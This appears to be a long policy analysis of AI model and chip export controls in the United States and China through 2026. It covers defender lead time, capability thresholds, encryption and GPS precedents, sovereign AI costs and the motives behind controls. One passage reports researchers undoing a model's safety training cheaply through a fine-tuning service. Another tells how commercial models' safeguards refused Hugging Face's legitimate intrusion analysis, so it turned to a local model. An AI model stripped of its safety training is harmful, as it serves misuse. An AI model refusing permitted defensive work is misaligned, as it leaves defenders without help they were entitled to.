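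Developers are better placed than licensing officials to provide those defences. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger measures in October, and that hiding a model's reasoning from users makes copying harder. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that American laboratories have also asked Congress for antitrust protection so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. With that protection, a laboratory that spots a suspicious account could warn its competitors with less legal risk.

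### Giving defenders a head start

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Commerce's second letter in June 2026 followed similar reasoning, since it restored Mythos 5 first to American organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The value of this time depends on whether such organisations can finish their repairs before open models catch up.

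Commey gives a formula for the chance that a chosen defender deploys its protection before adversaries find a substitute or the model becomes public. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S, and the model becomes public after τ years, the chance is μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)). The following results use Commey's example rate of 0.95 a year for adversaries and a window of 148 days, the longest that Fable 5 stayed ahead of open models on Raschka's index. Defenders who need about five months on average succeed 55 per cent of the time, and those who need a year succeed 28 per cent of the time. Helping defenders install repairs faster can therefore help as much as a longer restriction.

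The formula covers only the defenders on the list. Commey describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to investigate an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026. It asked commercial models to analyse records of the attacker's actions, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A licence list could similarly exclude a genuine defender.

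The advantage of a place on the list may also be modest. In two tests that the evaluation company Vals ran on simulated company networks, OpenAI's restricted cyber model Daybreak completed 81 per cent of the tasks on average and DeepSeek's open model completed 73 per cent, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The models followed multi-step instructions in these tests, so the results are weaker evidence about inventing new attacks. The advantage may be larger there, since the joint British and American assessment found a much wider gap.

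### Whether restriction makes matters worse

*The Open-Weight Paradox* offers some evidence for its claim that restriction pushes users towards unsupervised tools. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in seven months, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, of whom 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. It also points out that closed models can be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers undid a model's safety training for less than 20 cents by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

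These examples show that people evade restrictions, but none shows that a control on weights increased harm. The smugglers moved chips, and the employees broke company rules on public tools. A provider that discovers tampering in its fine-tuning service can close the account or change the service, but it can do nothing about a copy of the model on someone else's computer. Users who turn to an open model may also get a less dangerous one, as they would have with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

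The reply is convincing as long as closed models have a dangerous ability that open models lack. Once an open model has the same ability, restricting the closed one protects nobody from it, and the paper's concern about unsupervised use becomes more persuasive. The paper accepts part of this argument, acknowledging that export controls and licences can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

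### Thresholds that catch the wrong models

Officials need a test to decide which models are worth controlling. The American rule of January 2025 used training compute, and China's draft adds size and ranking. Each of these measures can cover a model that is no more capable than uncontrolled ones, or miss a model that is more capable.

Epoch AI's table of models makes the problem with compute visible.

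| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered only Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 used about one eighty-sixth as much compute and scored about the same. The margins of error on all three scores overlap, so the table does not show that Kimi K2.5 was better than Grok 4. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but even if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three, Kimi K2.5 would still fall below the threshold. Developers learn to get more from each operation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

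A model's size is a better guide to the hardware it needs than to what it can do. The 2-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft would have missed GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, although CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The same threshold would cover a poorly trained model with 2 trillion parameters.

Rankings measure results directly, but they vary by test. Kimi K3 came third on one software test and tenth on an index of practical work, @IT reports. One more strong competitor on the second list would have moved it out of the top ten without any change in the model. Rankings can also shift when testing companies revise their methods. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models slipped slightly when Artificial Analysis changed its index in the autumn. A top-ten rule always covers ten models, even if all ten are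 harmless or the eleventh is dangerous.

China's draft covers a model that meets any one of the three tests, so it is less likely to miss a capable model and more likely to cover a harmless one. A government worried about cyberattacks could instead test whether a model can carry them out, which would give it a better reason for each licence it required. It would also have to specify the software used with the model, since Semgrep's results varied so much with the tools. And it should run the tests itself, because DeepSeek's own benchmarks made V4 Pro look six months closer to the frontier than CAISI found.

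### What the encryption controls achieved

Governments have tried before to keep software from spreading abroad. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weak versions, typically limited to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key protecting a message from the export version of the Netscape browser by trying possible keys on his institute's computers for eight days. The American version used 128-bit keys, which had too many possible values for anyone to search.

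American export controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the source code of a newer version as books, which American law allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software. Programmers in other countries also wrote their own encryption software from published mathematics. The government loosened its rules in January 2000.

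Export controls on encryption were better at delaying the spread of strong encryption than at stopping it, because most people used whatever their browser came with. For much of the 1990s, many ordinary foreign users had weak encryption while a determined minority had the strong kind. This helped intelligence agencies that collected large amounts of ordinary traffic. It would help much less against a small group planning a serious attack, the case that most worries governments about AI. The weak versions also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on export-grade keys.

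*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from this history that controls work poorly on anything people can copy, and that model weights are more like encryption than like uranium centrifuges. That is true of published weights, which spread as easily as PGP did.

The comparison with encryption is much weaker for making a new model. A few programmers with ordinary computers could write strong encryption, so a control on American companies left hundreds of potential suppliers abroad. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and China control most such computing power. Few organisations can therefore supply a substitute, and governments can restrict the chips they need.

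Running a frontier model also takes scarce hardware. PGP ran on a home computer, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3, according to Commey. Most people who download the weights cannot run them on their own machines, although they can pay a company that hosts the model. Smaller models derived from it may spread further.

Encryption also reached a point where more strength hardly mattered. A 128-bit key was already too long to find by brute force, so a foreigner with a good program in 1999 had little reason to want a newer American one. AI models keep improving, so a user who is always four months behind the frontier remains at a disadvantage against users who are not. A control that only delays access can therefore have lasting value in this competition if the government renews it for each generation of models. It has much less value against a fixed danger,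 such as a model good enough to help a novice make a pathogen, because an attacker who waits will eventually get one.

Because hardware is scarce, controls can delay the spread of AI capabilities more easily than they could delay the spread of encryption, but they can prevent it permanently only if every producer withholds its weights. American licences cannot achieve that while Chinese laboratories publish theirs. Even an agreement between the two governments would need to become stricter as training gets cheaper.

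## What do controls cost the state that imposes them?

A control on a model causes a delay of months at best, but it may harm the country that imposes it for years. Foreign customers who have lost a service may look for a supplier that cannot withdraw it, and their governments may fund substitutes that nobody would otherwise have built.

### How a hub gives a government power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this kind of power comes from and how a government can use it up. Networks that carry money or information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. Companies create these hubs for commercial reasons, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries. It can read what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

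The government also needs domestic laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a company based in Belgium. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. American agencies could collect large amounts of data from internet companies, but they had no legal power to order those companies to cut off a country.

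Users stay with a hub as long as leaving would be worse for them. Every cut-off makes staying riskier, both for the target and for anyone who might be next. The most serious threat to American power would come from allies, which rely on these networks more than China or Russia does and are better able to build their own. Allies' attempts may still fail. After Washington left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that their companies could trade with Iran without American banks. It handled one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

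Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where a few American companies supply the leading closed models and answer to one government. In June 2026 Commerce used the kind of legal tool that was missing for the internet, although no court has confirmed that it had the authority. But customers can leave a model more easily than a payment network. A bank cannot usefully quit SWIFT on its own, because the banks it pays still use it. A company that stops using Claude loses nothing if its suppliers keep using it, and a developer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and repeating some tests. So if the theory is right, customers should leave American models faster than they leave the dollar, provided a good enough substitute exists.

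### What allies said and did in June 2026

Five days after the June letter, President Macron of France hosted a G7 lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Macron warned that it would be harmful if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The National Law Review reports that he meant harm to American AI companies as well as to the economies building on their products. According to Newsday (2026), he thought it good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for France's AI industry in case international cooperation broke down.

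Other leaders mostly asked for access. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said sharing the best models was in both sides' interest, and that Chancellor Merz of Germany wanted the technology to be available to all countries. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that Prime Minister Modi of India said democracies needed frontier models to protect critical infrastructure. These requests suggest that American leverage was intact in the short run. The allies had no equally good models of their own to switch to, so they asked to join the "trusted partners".

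Some Europeans blamed Washington, but Uljan Sharka of the Italian AI company Domyn said that officials had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic promoted its models' ability to find software flaws.

Competitors tried to take advantage. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the shutdown. The advertising probably was, but large models take a long time to train, so work on the models must have been well under way before the letter.

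Public spending follows the same pattern. The European Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty in June, before the letter. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the shutdown as another boost to that agenda.

There is less evidence that customers have changed what they buy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' continuity plans covered a supplier's failure but not a government order to stop supplying. Customers who had bought Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did because the order applied to the developer, so a second cloud provider would not have helped. A cautious buyer needs a second model, preferably one from a developer under another government or one whose weights the buyer already holds.

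### What OpenRouter's figures can show

Most claims about customers leaving American AI rest on data from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens it passes to each company's models. The earliest figures below come from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Quartz (2026) reports CNBC's figures for American companies, and Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total for February. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) covers the nine largest suppliers. The July estimate comes from eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

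| Period | Chinese models' share | Whose tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | As low as 1.2% in a week | All users; open models only | *State of AI* |
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | American companies | Quartz |
| Busiest weeks of 2025 | Nearly 30% | All users; open models only | *State of AI* |
| February 2026 | 61% | All users, most-used models | Gülen |
| Mid-April 2026 | 52% | All users, nine largest suppliers | CodeSOTA |
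| From 8 February to early July 2026 | Above 30% every week, with a peak of 46% | American companies | Quartz |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% | American companies | eWeek |

The shift began long before the shutdown. By several counts Chinese models already handled more than half of the traffic in the spring, and their share in February was about as high as any reported for the summer. The last two rows, 46 and 63 per cent, come from different analysts and cover nearly the same weeks, so the gap may only reflect how each of them counted rather than a jump after June.

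Price explains most of the shift. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. The best data are also on American companies, which are a poor guide to how foreigners reacted to a control on foreigners. A better test would compare what customers in Europe, Japan or India spent on American models before and after June.

Token counts also exaggerate how much business American companies have lost. Fortune reports that Anthropic has about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so its average token costs about seven times as much as everyone else's. Total traffic also rose 11-fold in a year, according to CodeSOTA, while the Chinese share went from 15 to 52 per cent. The other suppliers' traffic therefore grew about sixfold even though their share fell.

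OpenRouter leaves out most of the market: companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud platform, people who use ChatGPT or Claude as an app, and organisations that run open weights on their own machines. Its customers chose it because it makes switching easy, so they probably switch models earlier than a bank with a long contract. Companies can also use a Chinese model without paying a Chinese company. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes start-ups that use Chinese models through paid hosting companies to keep their data in the United States.

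### Did the shutdown help China?

In July 2026 the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research organisation, published *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, which argues that ad hoc American controls on models could help China. The order was ad hoc. Commerce published neither the letter nor any criteria, and it exempted no ally. A hospital in Leeds could not judge what would trigger the next order, so it had reason to treat every new American model as a risk. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise concludes that countries may pass over American AI and probably choose Chinese products instead.

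Defenders of the order can answer that it covered very little. It lasted eighteen days, and the two models had been on sale for three days when it began. Few customers had built much on them, although some lost work in progress, and Anthropic's older models kept running. In return, the government got a stronger filter and Anthropic's promise of early access to its most capable models. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, think the security case deserves "a fair hearing", because a hostile user who got past the safeguards might attack fragile financial systems.

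It is less clear that the order was necessary to win those commitments. Anthropic had worked with the government for nearly two years, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request, although companies are more likely to comply with a request when the government could issue an order.

Investors did not act as though American developers had lost their foreign customers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, examined prices around the release of Kimi K3, a month after the shutdown. Futures linked to Anthropic fell 1.8 per cent and those linked to OpenAI 5 per cent, while shares in Z.ai's parent, Zhipu AI, fell 35.1 per cent and those in MiniMax 17.1 per cent. The futures trade thinly and other news moved markets that week, so these figures are only suggestive. Taboga's explanation is that customers of large American companies pay not only for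 a model but also for convenient software, reliable service and a contract they trust. A sudden government order damages that trust, which matters more to American developers as open models catch up.

The order had costs inside the United States as well. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, judged that the order hurt the cyber defenders it was meant to protect. It also locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's best models for two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 per cent in 2025, before the order, so fewer are arriving to replace any who leave.

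The direct cost of the June order was therefore probably small, and much of it was avoidable. The access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski propose would have removed much of the uncertainty while Anthropic repaired its safeguards. Further orders like it would cost more, since customers could no longer treat the first as an accident.

### GPS and Galileo

Allies that fear losing access to a technology may build their own, even if they are never cut off, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately degraded the signal available to civilians, whose receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. EU governments agreed to develop their own system, Galileo, in 2002. In 2007 the United States announced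 that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal. Europe continued with Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016.

Russia revived its own system and China built another. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that a promise of access is never fully credible, even between allies. In their view, the problem is worse for AI, because private companies control the service and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

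Galileo is strong evidence that allies will pay to duplicate a system they fear being denied, though European governments also wanted aerospace jobs and a system under civilian control. The United States lost little money, since GPS is free to use, but it lost leverage, because switching off GPS now does far less harm to a country whose phones and ships also receive Galileo.

AI differs from satellite navigation in how long a duplicate stays useful. A ten-year-old satellite still provides a useful position fix, so Europe could take fourteen years to build a system as good as the original. An AI model that took fourteen years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished, and even a quickly made copy of today's best model would need replacing within months.

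### What dependent states can build

Governments call their response sovereign AI, which may mean anything from training a national frontier model to running a foreign one on domestic computers. Woodward and Rogoyski's rough figures show how widely these options differ.

| Task | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models on domestic computers, for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
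| Adapting an open model to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Setting rules for data and auditing the systems in use | Modest; mainly legal work |
| One frontier training programme | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026; perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027 |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power |

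A small country can afford the first four, but most states cannot afford the last two. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, a country that matched the leaders once would have to spend six to twelve times as much to match them again two years later.

The cost of training a model to match an older one falls quickly. Better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so matching a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would cost a little over $2 million in 2026. A government can always get an older model, which is good enough for sorting security logs and deciding which software to repair first, but less useful against an attacker with a newer one.

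Even well-funded programmes rely on the two producers. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each, all imported. Five would hold fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has at one site. About 70 per cent of the sovereign projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one. According to the National Law Review, the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for relying on components trained elsewhere.

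Running models locally costs extra too. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that local AI costs 10 to 30 per cent more, and likens the difference to an insurance premium. June's shutdown lasted eighteen days, about 5 per cent of a year. If that happened every year, the premium would pay for itself only for customers who lost at least two to six times what they normally paid for the model over those days. Losses that large are plausible for a bank or an electricity grid, but not for a company that uses AI to draft its marketing. The premium makes more sense for customers who fear a much longer cut-off.

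### The same doubt about Chinese models

Most affordable plans for sovereign AI depend on open weights, and the best of these are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski report Peterson's warning that countries using them as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its mind, for example after someone attacks Chinese interests with a Chinese model. China's October draft put that possibility into legal form. Thorbecke writes that the draft worried foreign start-ups and research institutions that had come to depend on these models.

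Foreign users also have reason to doubt the supply of Chinese models, but less than with American services, which could be cut off and leave them unable to work. If Beijing withheld the next model, copies already downloaded abroad would keep working, though their users would risk falling behind. Beijing also published a draft and invited comments, whereas the Commerce Department gave no notice.

Washington could also make Chinese open models a weaker hedge against dependence on American services. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on access to these models, a group representing 179 founders and companies urged the administration to leave them available to American builders. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on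 a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. If such limits extended to allies, the United States could cut a dependent state off from American services and also make it harder for that state to obtain Chinese models.

Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to store open weights guards against this too, because a website or hosting company might have to withdraw them.

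## Why do states adopt these controls?

Despite these costs, the United States imposed controls on AI models in January 2025 and June 2026, and China is preparing its own. A common explanation is that officials act because an incident alarms them. Seven other explanations do not depend on an incident, and each would produce a different pattern of controls.

| Explanation | The pattern it would produce |
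|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Controls tighten as models become more dangerous, and cover foreigners everywhere |
| Rivalry | Controls aim at one country and tighten as it catches up |
| Leverage and retaliation | Controls appear during disputes, and governments relax them in return for concessions |
| Protection of companies and know-how | Controls cover trade secrets and takeovers, but spare exports that companies want to make |
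| Possession of a choke point | Only states that dominate the supply adopt controls |
| Imitation | One state adopts its rival's tests and thresholds |
| Contests inside governments | Policy changes when another department takes charge, even if little has changed abroad |

### Stated reasons and real ones

Officials' statements are weak evidence of their motives, because the law favours some reasons over others. The regulation behind the June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models applies only where there is a risk involving military-intelligence users. World Trade Organization rules give governments more room to restrict exports for security reasons than for the benefit of their own companies. Officials with almost any of the seven motives would therefore have reason to cite national security.

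*Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) counts measures by China, the EU and the United States between 2009 and 2024 that favoured domestic companies over foreign ones. From 2020, when the United States gave a reason for an export restriction, it was usually national security. About half of the restrictions adopted before 2020 were still in force a year later, compared with more than 80 per cent of those that China and the United States adopted in 2023 and 2024.

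These figures show how governments justify restrictions, which may differ from why they want them. For measures before 2023, a language model inferred the reasons from official texts. The fact that a rule remains on the books can also mislead, as with the American control-list entry for model weights, which BIS never enforced. Better evidence comes from cases where two motives would lead to different decisions, from what a rule leaves out, and from who argued for or against it.

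### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporters would need licences to send China the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Americans would also need permission to help Chinese factories make such chips. The official aims were to restrict China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights, and BIS restated them in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. BIS worried that the Chinese army would use the chips to design weapons and speed up military decisions, and that the police would use them for surveillance. Beijing encouraged companies to share technology with the army, so American officials put little trust in a buyer's promise of civilian use.

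Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also called export controls a "new strategic asset", a phrase that Mastanduno (2025) quotes in a comparison with Cold War controls. SIPRI notes that the United States openly says it uses export controls to sustain its technological leadership and promote its economic interests, as well as to protect its security.

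In *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, Velliet used legal texts, speeches and interviews with people involved in the policy to trace how the purpose of American export controls changed. After the Cold War, officials mainly treated the controls as a way to enforce the law and stop the spread of weapons. They came to use them to restrict China's access to technology because they had changed their view of how economic and security interests are connected and had widened their definition of national security. This method is well suited to showing how officials' thinking changed, but less suited to showing whether they would have acted without that change, since interviewees tend to present past decisions as reasoned ones.

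The United States used controls to protect its technological lead before its rivalry with China. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* discusses a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, who found that early Cold War controls aimed to preserve the country's lead time over the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, as foreign competition in chips grew, officials gave more weight to American companies' market share.

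*New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts* (Aggarwal and Reddie, 2025) draws on Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim's theory that a leading state has a strong incentive to intervene when a rising power's inventions threaten the leader's military edge or the international order it dominates. The theory fits October 2022 well, but it does not fit June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut off Canadians and Britons along with everyone else. It also fits poorly with January 2026, when Washington let China buy better chips while Chinese models were only months behind.

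### Why one administration kept changing course

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, eased chip sales to China in January 2026, began promoting AI exports, and then tightened the chip rules in November 2026.

Complaints from companies and foreign governments explain much of the first decision. Days before it, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they could not count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The administration also wanted leverage. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that it planned to negotiate chip access country by country instead of setting fixed caps. Hours after the announcement, made during President Trump's tour of the Middle East, the American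 chip designers Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia.

BIS had justified the control on weights by citing the danger of terrorists obtaining a model. If fear of misuse had guided officials, they would have kept at least this control, which few companies had complained about. They seem to have dropped it because it belonged to a rule they disliked for its limits on chips.

The January 2026 decision is harder to explain by rivalry. BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times that of the A100, which BIS restricted in 2022. BIS required sellers to have the chips tested by a third party, exclude military uses and limit Chinese sales to half of their American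 volume. In December 2025 Trump had said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds.

Supporters of limited chip sales to China argue that the sales help the United States compete. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, explains their reasoning that a complete ban pushes Chinese companies to develop replacements, whereas a limited supply of older chips may keep them buying American products and trailing behind. Critics at two Washington research groups accepted the aim but disputed the method. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubted that BIS could verify how Chinese buyers used the chips, and warned that the sales would add greatly to China's computing power. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security thought that selling all the newly eligible chips could narrow the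 American lead.

Rivalry with China can justify either banning or allowing a sale, depending on what American officials believe about Chinese substitutes. It is therefore a good explanation of their debates, but it is hard to predict their decisions from it.

The American AI Exports Program is based on the same belief that foreigners should depend on American technology. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and on 16 March 2026 the Commerce Department's trade promotion office invited groups of American companies to propose packages for foreign buyers. A standing group must offer everything from chips and data storage to models, security and applications, while a group formed for one deal can supply just the parts that deal requires. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups in consultation with the State and Energy Departments, among others.

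Three days earlier, the White House had recorded the withdrawal of a very different plan from the same department. Under this BIS draft, according to Fudan University's account of press reports, foreign buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have qualified for a licence exception, but only after detailed checks on their business and owners. Larger buyers would probably have needed official approval before applying for a licence. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the worldwide licensing suggested that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security. The United Arab Emirates had already made a similar bargain, accepting the removal of Huawei equipment and pledging about $1.4 trillion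 of investment in American energy and AI projects over ten years. But a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position, which suggests that not everyone in the administration wanted this kind of leverage.

Fear of misuse best explains the June letter. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released its most capable model, restricted allies as well as rivals, and relented once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. But an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness in the safeguards. Commerce probably restricted foreigners because export law was the quickest tool it had, and no statute allowed it to stop a release at home. Fear of misuse also cannot explain why BIS deleted the entry for weights in November, when models were far more capable than in January 2025, or why no American rule has ever covered open weights.

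By the autumn, the most visible conflict over export controls was inside the cabinet. Since 2025, officials in several departments had wanted to add Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive American goods without a licence. They suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. In Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the record that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured the listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen".

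Axios's *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a confrontation in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, but this account is less certain. People familiar with the dispute said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted the listing because it might worsen trade tensions with China, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* (2026). Commerce denied that the conversation took place. Trump later said that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid an escalation, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. If so, the threat of Chinese retaliation had been delaying American controls.

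WilmerHale notes that BIS's announcement of the November rule described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule in this way. The announcement is the strongest evidence that a contest inside the government decided an export control, because BIS, the losing side, published it.

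Although the Treasury took the stricter side in the contest, the Commerce Department also supported some controls. WilmerHale points out that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill giving it power over remote access to chips. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* shows that officials were drafting the rule by late August. The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in November, after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, may have hastened the rule but did not prompt it.

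Some lawyers call the November rule *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It is stricter than the rule it replaced in one respect, because the old rule would have treated an order of more than twice the new computing power limit as small enough to export without a licence. But the new limit is aimed mainly at Chinese customers, whereas the old caps applied to most buyers in friendly countries.

The Trump administration's decisions on chips are more consistent than they first appear. It promoted sales to friendly countries, allowed China older chips under conditions, and tried to keep the newest ones out of Chinese hands. On the day BIS released the November rule, Trump said that selling "the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China,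 welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race". Disputes between departments help to explain when each measure appeared and how strict it was, but rivalry, trade and the interests of chip companies explain why the departments wanted different things.

### What Beijing wants

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was considering limits on AI exports months before it published its October draft. In early July, Reuters reported that the ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. One person familiar with the talks said officials also raised the ideas of treating any leak or theft of private AI technology as an offence under the national security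 law and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, had said that China needed its own Mythos. This fear is a good reason to build such a model and perhaps to keep it secret, but a poor reason to restrict exports of ordinary Chinese models, because that would not protect Chinese computers from an American model.

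The ministry presented the October draft in broad terms as a matter of national security, and said in its question-and-answer statement that it had consulted international practice. ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect the state, but notes that President Xi does not separate the two. He said in a 2020 speech that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

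The desire to protect know-how explains the draft's contents better than any other motive. The draft restricts the training methods and source code that Chinese companies usually keep private even when they publish the weights. It does not restrict API access, through which foreign customers learn little about how a developer made its model. The registration rules also cover changes of ownership, such as Meta's purchase of Manus.

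The companies, however, may not have asked for this protection. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and none of the three companies commented on them. The October draft was much milder than the limits on overseas access discussed in the summer, and it included automatic licences for open releases, which exporters would have wanted. Lobbying could explain the difference, but so could officials' wish to keep Chinese models popular abroad. Protecting know-how also does not explain some entries, such as those on the languages spoken in China and on models trained on sensitive data, which fit a concern for state security.

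Other analysts think China uses these controls to gain leverage. ChinaTalk describes China's export Catalogue as a toolbox of technologies that other countries depend on, so far mostly in rare earths, magnets and batteries. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, likewise finds that Beijing has refined its export controls to pursue strategic interests. The best AI example is still from 2020, when China added recommendation algorithms to the Catalogue three weeks after Trump moved to force a sale of TikTok.

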